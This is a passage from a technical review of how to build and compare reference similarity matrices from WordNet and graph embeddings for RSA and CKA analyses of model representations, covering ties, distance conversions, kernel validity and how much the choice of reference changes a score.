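Path2vec has the highest correlations, as expected, because each entry in its row comes from a separate model trained on that measure. The other rows show how much an ordinary graph embedding can differ from path length even when both use the same edges. Jiang–Conrath has the lowest correlation with each of the first four embeddings and ties for the lowest with the fifth, probably because it depends on word counts that the graph does not contain.

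Leacock–Chodorow and path length rank all pairs identically, so each of the first four embeddings has the same rank correlation with both. Path2vec's correlations differ because it was trained separately on each measure's values. A change of formula that has no effect on a rank correlation when applied directly can therefore have a small effect when an embedding is trained on the formula's values.

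These correlations probably overstate the agreement for a full reference matrix. FSE has a correlation of 0.90 with Leacock–Chodorow here, but its developers reported 0.73 over about 5 million pairs of WordNet's core nouns. Kutuzov and colleagues chose SimLex partly because most pairs of synsets are unrelated, and they saw little use in knowing whether an ambulance is more similar to a general or to a president. But a reference matrix for a mixed list consists largely of unrelated pairs.

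The main benefit of path2vec is speed. Comparing one synset with all the others took 30 seconds with Leacock–Chodorow in NLTK and 0.007 seconds with vectors. At the slower rate, comparing all pairs among 3,000 concepts would still take less than half an hour, so there is little reason to replace the exact measure with an approximation in a WordNet study of ordinary size.

### Four ways to turn WordNet into vectors

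*Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness* (Branco, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) compares four methods of embedding the same graph, each producing 300-dimensional vectors for the 60,000 WordNet words with the most outgoing links.

Like TransE, edge reconstruction learns to tell real triples from false ones, but it uses a different scoring rule. The random-walk method works much like DeepWalk. Matrix factorisation starts from the table of links, sums the paths of every length between each pair of words, giving longer paths less weight, and compresses the result. The last method compresses a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) for directly linked words only. The table below gives Spearman correlations between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings.

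| Ratings | PMI | Edge reconstruction | Factorisation | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (similarity) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| WordSim-353 (similarity) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Rubenstein–Goodenough (similarity) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| WordSim-353 (relatedness) | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MEN (relatedness) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| MTurk-771 (relatedness) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

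The graph embedding results on Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs range from 0.26 to 0.78. On the same list, Resnik, Lin, Jiang–Conrath and Leacock–Chodorow had Pearson correlations between 0.78 and 0.84 in Budanitsky and Hirst's tests. "A graph embedding of WordNet" is therefore a much less specific description of a reference matrix's source than "a WordNet similarity formula".

Random walks did best on five of the six lists, but they are not best for every graph. Branco and colleagues also used the vectors to predict people's brain activity for 60 nouns, a test where guessing would score 50%. On WordNet, random walks and factorisation both scored 69%, ahead of PMI at 63% and edge reconstruction at 61%. They repeated the test with vectors from a graph of word associations, built by asking people which words a cue brings to mind. On that graph, PMI scored 81%, edge reconstruction 76%, random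 walks 74% and factorisation 54%.

### Dot product, cosine or Euclidean distance

The researcher still has to choose how to measure distance between the finished vectors, and a simple construction shows how much this choice can matter. Each concept in the example taxonomy gets a vector with one coordinate per edge. The coordinate is the square root of the edge's Jiang–Conrath length if the edge lies on the path from the root to the concept, and 0 otherwise.

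The dot product of two concepts then adds up the lengths of the edges their paths share, which gives Resnik's similarity exactly. The squared Euclidean distance gives the Jiang–Conrath distance. Cosine is close to Lin's similarity, except that it divides by the geometric mean of the two information contents instead of the arithmetic mean.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Squared Euclidean distance |
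|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| dog–owl | 1.02 | 0.38 | 4.17 |
| dog–car | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

With the same vectors, the dog is closer to the owl by dot product or cosine, and closer to the car by Euclidean distance. The results differ because the owl's vector is long. If all vectors have the same length, the three measures rank all pairs identically, but rescaling the vectors to the same length amounts to choosing cosine.

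The natural measure for comparing graph embeddings is the one used to train them, which is the dot product for path2vec, hyperbolic distance for Poincaré embeddings and Euclidean distance for TransE. TransE's training objective alone does not determine the cosines between entity vectors, because adding the same vector to every entity changes the cosines but leaves all of the model's errors unchanged. The original version of TransE limits this problem by fixing the length of every entity vector at 1.

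### Dimension and training graph

Adding dimensions does not always bring embedding distances closer to those in the graph. Path2vec's agreement with human ratings tended to rise with the number of dimensions and levelled off beyond 600. DeepWalk gained little from more dimensions, and node2vec did unexpectedly badly at 200.

A follow-up paper by Kutuzov, Dorgham and colleagues (2019), *Making Fast Graph-based Algorithms with Graph Metric Embeddings*, tested path2vec on samples of two general knowledge graphs, Freebase and DBpedia. The test set had equal numbers of pairs at each path length from 1 to 7. Path2vec matched the shortest-path distances better than the other embeddings did, and its match improved with more dimensions. On DBpedia, all the other embeddings matched the distances less well as dimensions were added.

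Results also depend on whether walks can follow edges in both directions. Zhong and Rajapakse ran node2vec on a graph of Gene Ontology terms and the proteins linked to them, and used the vectors to predict which proteins interact. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true interaction above a false one. For human proteins and the ontology's biological process terms, cosine similarity between node2vec vectors scored 0.851 when walks could follow edges both ways, compared with 0.826 for Resnik and 0.807 for Lin. When walks could follow edges in only one direction, the node2vec score fell to 0.803, below both.

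This may be because a walk can't come back down if edges lead only from a concept to its parent. In the example taxonomy, a walk from dog would climb to entity and stop there, so it could never reach cat.

The size of the graph can matter as much as the method. When Branco and colleagues doubled their WordNet vocabulary to 120,000 words, PMI's accuracy in predicting brain activity rose from 63% to 73%, matching random walks. Adding concepts can also change the distances between existing ones because training fits all the vectors together, whereas adding a leaf to a taxonomy leaves existing path lengths unchanged.

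### Changes from one training run to the next

Most of these methods start from random vectors and make further random choices during training, so two runs on the same graph produce different vectors. This matters for a reference matrix only if the distances change too.

Méroué and colleagues trained seven knowledge-graph models with five random seeds each, on samples of WordNet, Freebase and Wikidata. With DistMult, a simpler relative of ComplEx, an entity in the Freebase sample kept on average only 5.6 of its 10 nearest neighbours from one run to another. This instability did not show in the usual link-prediction score, which was 0.312 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

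They also varied the sources of randomness one at a time: the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the choice of false triples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training. Each one alone caused a similar amount of instability. Training on a different graphics card with every seed fixed did too, so publishing the seed does not guarantee that others can reproduce the distances.

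Neighbour lists are a strict test, however, and RSA uses the whole distance matrix. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, measured the stability of both neighbour lists and the overall pattern of distances for five methods, with vectors of 4 to 4,096 coordinates. For node2vec, the overall pattern was generally very stable, and often nearly identical between runs at high dimensions. Its neighbour lists also became more stable with more coordinates, but did not agree as closely. Two other methods, GraphSAGE and VERSE, often became less stable again at high dimensions. On artificial networks, node2vec generally needed more coordinates for its results to stabilise when the graph was larger.

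An RSA score based on node2vec may therefore be more reliable than the neighbour lists suggest. But Schumacher and colleagues did not test knowledge graphs, so it is unclear how far this applies to models such as TransE or ComplEx. The variation between runs also seems to depend on the embedding method. Over Branco and colleagues' three runs on Rubenstein and Goodenough's pairs, the standard deviation of the correlation was 0.048 for edge reconstruction and 0.010 for random walks.

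A researcher can check whether the RSA score depends on the training run by training the graph embedding several times and computing the score against each run. If the scores vary, it is reasonable to average the distance matrices rather than the vectors, because the coordinates of separate runs do not correspond.

node2vec vectors can vary with parameter settings as well as seeds. Hacker (2022), in *On the Surprising Behaviour of node2vec*, found that the vectors can be unstable even between related settings of parameters such as the length and number of walks. Repeating a run with new seeds but the same settings will not reveal this instability.

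### Using every relation in a large graph

Graph embeddings are attractive mainly because they can use all the relations in a graph at once. Shortest paths in Wikidata hardly distinguish one pair of people from another because of the hub "human". Vectors can distinguish them because training also uses people's occupations, teams, birthplaces and other links. Wu–Palmer and the information-content measures cannot use these links without an extra rule for combining them with the taxonomy.

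Graph embeddings also scale well because, after training, each distance takes one short calculation, however many edges the graph has. Since the knowledge base also has vectors, a researcher can use the same distance measure on both sides of the comparison or learn a map from one space to the other.

Using graph embeddings makes the entries of the reference matrix hard to explain. A path length of 4 corresponds to four particular links, whereas a distance of 0.83 between two vectors depends on the whole graph and on every training choice. If training includes every relation, the distance also mixes similarity with relatedness in unknown proportions. Training on class links alone would reduce this mixing, but for a taxonomy the formulas already give exact distances without training.

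## Turning the scores into a matrix that RSA or CKA can use

RSA needs dissimilarities and CKA needs similarities. Many of the measures produce similarities, but path length and Jiang–Conrath are distances, so the researcher has to convert any scores that don't match the method. The researcher also has to choose a statistic that handles the many ties in a taxonomy. Some of these steps don't affect the result, but others can make two unrelated tables look alike.

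### Converting similarities

The usual ways to turn a similarity s into a dissimilarity are 1 − s, 1/s and −log s. All three put the pairs in the same order, so the choice does not affect Spearman's correlation, as with the rescalings of path length. *Geometric Stability* (2026) proves that the correlation stays the same even when the table contains ties.

Pearson's correlation does depend on the conversion. With the path-based similarity s = 1/(1 + d) in the five-concept example, the correlation is 0.79 for 1 − s, 0.84 for −log s and 0.88 for 1/s. The last of these equals 1 + d, so it restores the original path lengths. The size of the effect varies between measures, and with Wu–Palmer similarities all three conversions give 0.96.

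Lin's measure gives a similarity of 0 to all six animal–artefact pairs. The conversion 1 − s turns these zeros into 1, but the other two conversions turn them into infinity, and software that silently drops infinite entries would leave only four of the ten pairs. Resnik's similarity can exceed 1. The dog–cat pair scores 1.05, so 1 − s gives −0.05. A negative dissimilarity is harmless in a Pearson or rank correlation, because neither changes when every entry shifts by the same amount.

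Using ranks avoids most of these decisions but discards the sizes of the dissimilarities. In one simulated experiment in *Representational models*, rank correlation was substantially worse than Pearson correlation at identifying the correct model, but in the simulations in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021), it did as well or better. For a knowledge base, losing the sizes seems acceptable either way, because they depend so much on an arbitrary choice of formula.

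### Ties

In the example, path length puts six of the ten pairs at the same distance. Spearman's correlation gives tied pairs the average of the ranks they occupy, so each of the six gets 7.5, the average of ranks 5 to 10. It then divides by the spread of the ranks. More ties make this spread smaller, which raises the table's score.

Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement, but its divisor still includes every comparison. Schütt and colleagues recommend a faster alternative, ρ<sub>a</sub>, which is the average Spearman correlation over all random ways of breaking the ties. There is no need to break any ties in practice, because a formula gives the average directly:

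$$\rho_a=\frac{12\sum_i x_i y_i}{m^3-m}-\frac{3(m+1)}{m-1}.$$

Here m is the number of pairs, and x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the average ranks of pair i in the two tables.

The example shows why this matters. The same-branch rule from the start only separates organisms from artefacts.

| Reference | Spearman | ρ<sub>a</sub> | τ<sub>A</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-branch rule | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
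| Path length | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Wu–Palmer | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The same-branch rule scores highest under Spearman's correlation, even though it is the crudest. Path length makes four comparisons that the same-branch rule leaves tied, because it puts both dog–cat and chair–car closer together than dog–owl and cat–owl. In the embeddings, this order holds for dog–cat but not for chair–car, so path length gets two of the four comparisons right, no better than guessing. ρ<sub>a</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> therefore score the two rules equally, whereas Spearman's correlation gives path length a lower score for breaking the ties. Wu–Palmer gets one more comparison right, because it also puts dog–cat closer together than chair–car, and it scores highest under ρ<sub>a</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub>.

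This is why Nili and colleagues advise using τ<sub>A</sub> when some references contain many ties. They warn that Matlab's built-in Kendall function instead computes τ<sub>B</sub>, which corrects for ties and is more likely to favour the simplified table.

The choice between Spearman's correlation and ρ<sub>a</sub> matters much less when comparing several models with one reference. If the embedding distances contain no ties, as is normal, Spearman's correlation is a fixed multiple of ρ<sub>a</sub> for that reference, so both put the models in the same order. Spearman's correlation can give the wrong answer only when comparing references, for instance to see whether Wu–Palmer fits a model better than path length does.

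A drawback of the tie-resistant statistics is that a perfect score is no longer 1. In the example, the highest possible values with path length are 0.78 for ρ<sub>a</sub> and 0.62 for τ<sub>A</sub>. Dividing each score by its maximum would again favor crude rules. For ρ<sub>a</sub>, the same-branch rule would then get 1.00 and path length 0.94.

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) used Spearman's correlation to compare a model that had learned by exploring a small grid with two references. The first was 1/(1 + distance) between positions on the grid. The second, which has far more ties, was 1 if the agent faced the same way in both states and 0 otherwise. After 10,000 training steps, the correlation was 0.23 for position and 0.05 for direction. Fang attributes the gap to the second reference having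 only two values. But if the four directions are equally common, a model that ranked every same-direction pair above every other pair would score about 0.75, so ties alone can hardly explain a gap this large.

### The triangle inequality

Path length satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that going through a third concept is never shorter than going directly, even when concepts have several parents. The dissimilarity 1 − Wu–Palmer satisfies it in a tree, but not in every graph.

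Suppose "animal" is the root, with "canine" and "domestic animal" directly below it, and "dog" below both. The depths are 1 for animal, 2 for its children and 3 for dog.

| Pair | Wu–Palmer similarity | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| canine–domestic animal | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| canine–dog | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.20 |
| dog–domestic animal | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.20 |

The route through dog has length 0.40, which is shorter than the direct distance of 0.50. Dog is close to both parents, but the parents' only common ancestor is the root.

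Jiang–Conrath can fail in the same way. Suppose a corpus mentions 100 animals, of which 20 are dogs, 10 are other canines, 10 are other domestic animals and 60 are neither. Canine and domestic animal then each have a probability of 0.30, and dog has 0.20. The distance between the two parents is 2.41, while dog is only 0.41 from each, so the route through dog has length 0.81. For this graph, the inequality fails whenever

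$$p(\text{dog})>p(\text{canine})\,p(\text{domestic animal}),$$

that is, whenever dogs are more common than the overlap would be if being canine and being domestic were independent. If both parent categories are rare, the product on the right is tiny, so the condition is easy to meet.

Leaving the parents off the list doesn't always help. Orum and Joslyn (2009), in *Valuations and Metrics on Partially Ordered Sets*, point out that Jiang–Conrath is a true distance on a tree, but they give a graph where concepts can have multiple parents and it can fail to be a true distance for three concepts that are all at the bottom.

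For RSA these failures are mostly harmless. Adding 0.1 to each of the three Wu–Palmer dissimilarities makes them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which satisfy the triangle inequality, and adding a constant to every entry changes neither Pearson's nor Spearman's correlation. Schütt and colleagues do the same, and they prefer the word "dissimilarity" because RSA does not need a true distance. The failures matter if the researcher wants to reproduce the values, for example by drawing the concepts as points on a map or training vectors to match the distances. Path length is the simplest alternative in that case. *A new family of distances over partially ordered sets* (2026) proposes others that need only the order of the concepts, with no counts or depths.

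### Path length as a squared distance

CKA has a stricter requirement than RSA. It treats the similarity matrix as a table of dot products, so there should be a set of vectors, one per concept, with those dot products. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite, or a valid kernel. Equivalently, it has no negative eigenvalues. For a centred table of dot products, the eigenvalues measure how widely the points spread along a set of perpendicular directions, and spread can't be negative.

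On a tree, path length meets this requirement after a simple conversion. The vectors that reproduced Jiang–Conrath distances had one coordinate per edge, and they reproduce path length if every edge has length 1. Each edge leads down to a different node, so a concept's vector has a 1 for itself and for each of its ancestors except the root, and 0 elsewhere. The vectors for dog and owl differ in four coordinates (mammal, dog, bird and owl), so the squared Euclidean distance between them is 4, the same as the path length.

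This works for any two concepts a and b in a tree. Their vectors agree on every ancestor they share and differ on every node below the lowest common subsumer on either side. There is one such node for each edge on the path, so

$$\lVert u_a-u_b\rVert^2=d(a,b).$$

Double centring turns squared distances back into dot products:

$$G=-\tfrac12\,HDH,$$

where D is the matrix of path lengths and H is the centring matrix from the definition of CKA. The entries of G are the dot products of the vectors u after moving their average to the origin, so G is a valid kernel. Since CKA centres its inputs and ignores their scale, the researcher can simply enter −D as the similarity matrix. For the five example concepts and the dot products of their embeddings, this gives a CKA of 0.90. The same conversion works for Jiang–Conrath distances on a tree.

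The natural counterpart of path length is therefore the squared distance between embeddings. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear transformation of a language model's word vectors that would make distances match path lengths in a parse tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They found that squared distances consistently worked better than unsquared ones, but left the reason as an open question. For one layer of BERT, the predicted distances had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the true path lengths, compared with 0.73 for a baseline that used a layer with random weights to combine information across the sentence.

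*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) explains why the square root of path length in a tree is a Euclidean distance. It places each child one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to every other edge. A path of m edges is then m perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras the squared straight-line distance between its ends is m.

They also show that points in Euclidean space can't reproduce the plain distances of most trees. Take a node with three children, A, B and C. Each child is 1 from the parent and 2 from the other children, so the parent must lie halfway between A and B and also halfway between A and C. That puts B and C at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Only a chain, where no node has more than two neighbours, avoids this.

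The directions can be chosen at random, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Adding a random step for each child therefore gives approximately the right distances. This makes it more plausible that a trained model could have such a geometry, though it is not evidence that one does.

Squaring makes little difference to RSA. It doesn't affect ranks, and even with Pearson's correlation, an embedding of the five concepts with the ideal geometry would score 0.998 without squaring. CKA on dot products already corresponds to squared distances. Squaring matters mainly when you want to match the path lengths themselves, as Hewitt and Manning did.

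### Wu–Palmer and other similarities on a tree

Wu–Palmer similarity is also a valid kernel on a tree, so it needs no conversion. It is the product of 2 depth(s) and 1/(depth(a) + depth(b)), where s is the lowest common subsumer of concepts a and b. On a tree, depth(s) is the number of ancestors a and b share, counting each concept as its own ancestor. This number is the dot product of their ancestor vectors, with a coordinate added for the root, so the first factor is a valid kernel.

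For the second factor, write p and q for the two depths:

$$\frac{1}{p+q}=\int_0^1 t^{\,p-1/2}\;t^{\,q-1/2}\,dt.$$

For each value of t, the integrand is a number that depends only on a times a number that depends only on b. This is a dot product of one-coordinate vectors, so it is a valid kernel. A sum of valid kernels is also a valid kernel, so the integral, which is the second factor, is one too. By a theorem of Schur, multiplying two valid kernels entry by entry gives another valid kernel, which completes the proof. The same proof works for Lin's similarity with information content in place of depth, except at the root, where Lin's similarity is undefined.

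The similarity 1/(1 + d) is valid on a tree for a related reason. *Primary Non-QE Graphs on Six Vertices* (2022) notes that path length is a squared Euclidean distance exactly when q<sup>d</sup> is a valid kernel for every q between 0 and 1. Averaging q<sup>d</sup> over these values of q gives 1/(1 + d).

### Negative eigenvalues from multiple parents

None of these proofs holds when a node can have multiple parents. One shared child is not enough to stop path lengths from being squared distances between points, but two are. Suppose we add "domesticated fox" to the small graph above as a child of both canine and domestic animal, like dog. Three separate two-edge routes then connect the two parents, through animal, dog and domesticated fox. *Quadratic Embedding of Theta Graphs via Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Skrzypczyk, 2026) classifies graphs made of three such routes, and this one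 is among those whose path lengths are not squared distances between any set of points.

After double centring, the eigenvalues for these five concepts are 1, 1, 1, 0 and −0.2. Wu–Palmer also fails to produce a valid kernel on the same graph, with eigenvalues of 0.56, 0.50, 0.33, 0 and −0.08 after centring. So a graph distance can be valid, as path length always is, without producing a valid kernel.

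If the centred reference matrix has a negative eigenvalue, no embedding can reach a CKA of 1, and CKA can be negative. The researcher should therefore centre the matrix and compute its eigenvalues before using it. Tiny negative values, such as −10<sup>−15</sup>, are rounding errors. The usual remedy for larger ones is clipping, which replaces every negative eigenvalue with 0 and rebuilds the matrix from the rest.

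Clipping changes the reference, but often only slightly. For path length in the five-concept graph with the fox, it lengthens each of the six links from 1 to 1.17 and leaves the other four distances at 2. Without clipping, the highest possible CKA would be 0.993, so skipping it would make little difference here. The effect could be larger on a large graph with many shared children, so the negative eigenvalues' share of the total absolute value is worth reporting. If that share is large, cutting the graph down to a tree may be better than clipping, because readers can at least see which links were removed.

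Another option for Wu–Palmer is to replace each depth with a number of ancestors. The similarity is then twice the number of shared ancestors divided by the sum of the two concepts' ancestor counts, and the proof above holds for any graph. This is the same as Wu–Palmer on a tree, but it is a different measure when concepts have several parents, so the researcher should report it as a different measure.

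### Cosine without centring

Cosine is sometimes used to compare the tables themselves, as Christiansen and colleagues did. It multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the tables' vector lengths, without first subtracting each table's average. Since distances are never negative, every product is zero or positive, and the cosine tends to be high even when the tables are unrelated.

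In the example, the frequency-only table, which contains no taxonomy, has a Pearson correlation of 0.06 with path length but a cosine of 0.90. The embedding distances, which match path length well, have a cosine of 0.98 with it. Almost the whole difference in cosine between no relation and a good match therefore falls between 0.90 and 0.98.

If two lists are uncorrelated, their cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+c_1^2)(1+c_2^2)}},$$

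where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are their standard deviations divided by their averages. This is 0.89 for the two tables above. The less the distances vary relative to their average, the closer this baseline gets to 1, so a reference in which nearly all pairs are far apart will appear to match almost any model.

Cosine makes sense when 0 has a definite meaning in both sets of distances and the researcher wants to test whether the distances are proportional. Otherwise, subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine gives Pearson's correlation and removes the problem. A researcher who has to interpret an uncentred cosine can compute the baseline from the formula, or estimate it by shuffling the concept labels of one table many times and averaging the scores.

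The diagonal can cause a similar error even with Pearson's correlation. Every concept is at distance 0 from itself in both tables, so including the diagonal adds entries where the tables always agree. Including the five diagonal zeros raises the Pearson correlation between path length and the frequency-only table from 0.06 to 0.75. The effect shrinks as the list of concepts grows, because the diagonal becomes a smaller part of the table, but there is no reason to include the diagonal in RSA.

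## How far the reference matrices agree with one another

If two measures put the pairs in nearly the same order, a rank-based RSA score should rarely depend on which one the researcher picked. Most of the measures order the pairs in nearly the same way in the five-concept example. The table gives Spearman correlations over the ten pairs, with every measure expressed as a dissimilarity and information content calculated from the corpus counts.

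| | Path length | Wu–Palmer | Lin | Resnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu–Palmer | 0.996 | | | |
| Lin | 0.99 | 0.996 | | |
| Resnik | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| Jiang–Conrath | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Much of the agreement comes from the six pairs whose only common ancestor is the root. Path length, Wu–Palmer, Lin and Resnik all tie these pairs for least similar. On the other four pairs, the correlation between path length and Resnik falls from 0.93 to 0, because Resnik ranks chair–car as the least similar of the four, while path length ties it with dog–cat for the most similar.

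Jiang–Conrath's correlation with Lin instead rises from 0.45 to 1.00 on the same four pairs, so all disagreements between the two measures involve pairs that meet at the root.

### Five measures on 100 image classes

Brust and Denzler tested how well five similarity measures agree on WordNet. They matched each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs for training image classifiers, to a WordNet concept and computed all five measures for every pair of classes. The ten correlations among the measures averaged 0.89. They concluded that the order of the pairs would mostly reflect a universally agreed definition of similarity, if one existed, but cautioned that all five measures use the same hierarchy.

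The five measures are less varied than they look. One is path length. Another, from Resnik, subtracts path length from a constant, so it can differ from plain path length only where cutting the graph down to a tree changed a path. Two more compare sets of ancestors, counting each concept as its own ancestor. Maedche and Staab's measure J is the number of ancestors two concepts share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Sánchez's dissimilarity has a more complicated formula, but it simplifies to

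$$\log_2(2-J),$$

so these two measures rank all pairs identically. J is also closely related to Wu–Palmer. If W is the version of Wu–Palmer that counts ancestors instead of depth, then J = W/(2 − W), which always increases with W. On a tree, J therefore ranks pairs exactly as Wu–Palmer does.

The fifth measure is Jiang–Conrath with Zhou's intrinsic information content. The formula in the paper leaves out the logarithms in Zhou's descendant term. If the code omitted them too, that term is close to its maximum for all but very general concepts, so depth largely determines the result.

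In effect, the study compared path length, Wu–Palmer and a Jiang–Conrath distance computed without a corpus. If two of the ten correlations are 1 or close to 1, the other eight must average about 0.86. The study did not test Lin's measure, corpus counts or graph embeddings.

The 0.89 also seems to include each class paired with itself. Brust and Denzler report a correlation of 0.17 between the average of their measures and a baseline that is 1 for identical classes and 0 for all others. Without identical pairs, this baseline would be constant and would have no correlation with anything. When a fraction p of the pairs ranks above all the rest, and there are no other ties, the correlation between the ranks and such a baseline is

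$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

With 100 identical pairs out of 10,000, p is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.17, as reported. Identical pairs account for about 3% of the variance in the ranks, so removing them would lower the average agreement only slightly, from 0.89 to about 0.887.

### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

Yang and Yin compared eight measures, including three that use corpus counts. The average correlation between measures was 0.80 on 666 noun pairs and 0.79 on 3,000 verb pairs. Path length, Leacock–Chodorow and Wu–Palmer had an average correlation with one another of 0.98 on the nouns and 0.91 on the verbs. Lin and Jiang–Conrath had a correlation of 0.97 on the nouns, far above the 0.45 in the five-concept example.

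The invented word counts explain some of that gap, and the large share of similar pairs on rated word lists probably does too. Jarmasz and Szpakowicz printed the WordNet scores for each of Miller and Charles's 30 noun pairs, so this can be checked. The table splits the list into the 14 pairs that people rated above 2 out of 4 and the 16 they rated below 2.

| Measures compared | 14 similar pairs | 16 dissimilar pairs | All 30 pairs |
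|---|---|---|---|
| Path length and Lin | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Path length and Jiang–Conrath | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Lin and Jiang–Conrath | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The matrices agree much less on the dissimilar pairs. "Journey" and "car" are 13 edges apart and have a Lin similarity of 0, yet Jiang–Conrath puts them closer together than "monk" and "slave", which are four edges apart. "Journey" and "car" are presumably common enough in the corpus to have low information content, which keeps their Jiang–Conrath distance short.

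The correlation of 0.51 comes from only sixteen pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0 to 0.8. Still, the pattern matches the five-concept example and suggests that correlations on rated word lists overstate the agreement between whole matrices.

Kutuzov and colleagues tested TransR, node2vec and DeepWalk on the same 666 noun pairs, and all three agreed less closely with path length than Wu–Palmer does here. Hubert and colleagues found that even models from one family, such as TransE and TransD, differ considerably in which entities they treat as similar.

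### How far a score can move

A correlation of 0.89 between references sounds high enough to make the choice unimportant, but it leaves a lot of room. Suppose an embedding has a correlation of s with one reference, and that reference has a correlation of r with another. The embedding's correlation with the other reference must lie between

$$sr-\sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-r^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad sr+\sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-r^2)}.$$

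This is because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists after subtracting each list's average. With r = 0.89, the references are 27° apart, and with s = 0.40, the embedding is 66° from the first reference. The embedding can therefore be anywhere from 39° to 94° from the other reference, so their correlation can be anywhere from 0.77 down to −0.06. These limits also hold for Spearman's correlation, although ranks may not quite reach them.

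| Correlation between references | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.87 |
| 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.996 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

These are worst cases for an embedding that scores 0.40 on the first reference. The new score is exactly

$$sr+q\sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-r^2)},$$

where q is the partial correlation between the embedding and the second reference, that is, their correlation after removing what each shares with the first. If the embedding has nothing to do with the differences between the references, q is 0 and the score only slips from 0.40 to 0.36.

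A q near 0 seems a reasonable guess when both references are versions of path length. It is a much worse guess when one of them uses corpus counts, because word frequency then affects both the embedding and the difference between the references.

The same geometry shows when a change of reference can't reverse the ranking of two models. Let t be the correlation between the two models' own dissimilarity matrices. The model that scores higher on one reference is certain to score higher on the other if its lead is greater than

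$$\sqrt{2(1-t)(1-r^2)}.$$

The required lead is smaller when the models are similar. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, compared six image-recognition networks and found correlations above 0.89 between their similarity matrices. With t = 0.89 and r = 0.89, the required lead is 0.21. If t were 0.99, a lead of 0.06 would be enough. A lead below the required size may well survive the change of reference, but the correlation between the references doesn't guarantee it.

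### A constructed reversal

A researcher can easily build two models whose ranking reverses when the reference matrix changes. Suppose model B uses the vectors, described in the section on graph embeddings, whose squared Euclidean distances are the Jiang–Conrath distances, and model A uses the same vectors rescaled to length 1. The researcher compares concepts by Euclidean distance in both models.

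Model B then orders the ten pairs exactly as Jiang–Conrath does, and model A orders them exactly as Lin does, including the ties.

| Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Wu–Palmer | 0.996 | 0.45 |
| Resnik | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Lin | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Jiang–Conrath | 0.45 | 1.00 |

A researcher using Lin's measure would report that model A has learned the taxonomy perfectly and model B has learned it poorly. Using Jiang–Conrath, they would report the opposite. The models differ only in the lengths of their vectors, which are greater for rarer concepts in model B.

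Two models can switch rank even when the references agree more closely than these do. If one model copies the first reference and another copies the second, each will score higher on the reference it copies whenever the two references order the pairs differently at all. With a correlation of 0.89 between the references, each model would lead by 0.11 on its own reference. Differences of that size are common enough between real models that a reversal is worth checking for.

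### How the list of concepts affects agreement

A list that spans very different categories can make measures agree even if they have little else in common. Consider 50 animals and 50 tools. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,450 are within a category. Suppose two measures both put every one of these closer together than any animal–tool pair, but their orderings are otherwise unrelated. If p is the fraction of pairs within a category, and neither measure has ties, their Spearman correlation is

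$$3p(1-p),$$

which is 0.75 here. It rises to 0.86 if both measures also give all the animal–tool pairs the same value, as Resnik's measure does when they share one lowest common subsumer. With only the 50 animals on the list, the correlation would be 0. Broad categories have the largest effect. If the list had ten categories of ten concepts each, the same assumptions would give only 0.25.

Real measures don't separate categories this cleanly. Two animals deep in different branches can be more edges apart than a general kind of animal and a general kind of tool, and under corpus-based Jiang–Conrath the dog is closer to the car than to the owl. Still, the calculation shows that one broad division can produce a fairly high correlation. CIFAR-100 includes animals, plants, vehicles and furniture, so some of Brust and Denzler's 0.89 probably comes from such divisions.

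Comparisons with human ratings show a similar effect. Path length has a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings of Yang and Yin's 666 noun pairs, but the correlation falls to 0.49 within the pairs rated low in similarity, 0.26 within the medium pairs and 0.34 within the high pairs.

The list of items compared also changes a model's score, even when the measure stays the same. Huang and colleagues compared the image-recognition network AlexNet with Wu–Palmer similarities for 1,000 kinds of object and found a correlation of 0.56. Between 19 broad groups, such as birds and containers, the correlation was 0.65, but within the groups it averaged 0.38. A narrower list can also raise the score. The correlation was 0.70 for living things alone and 0.41 for artefacts alone.

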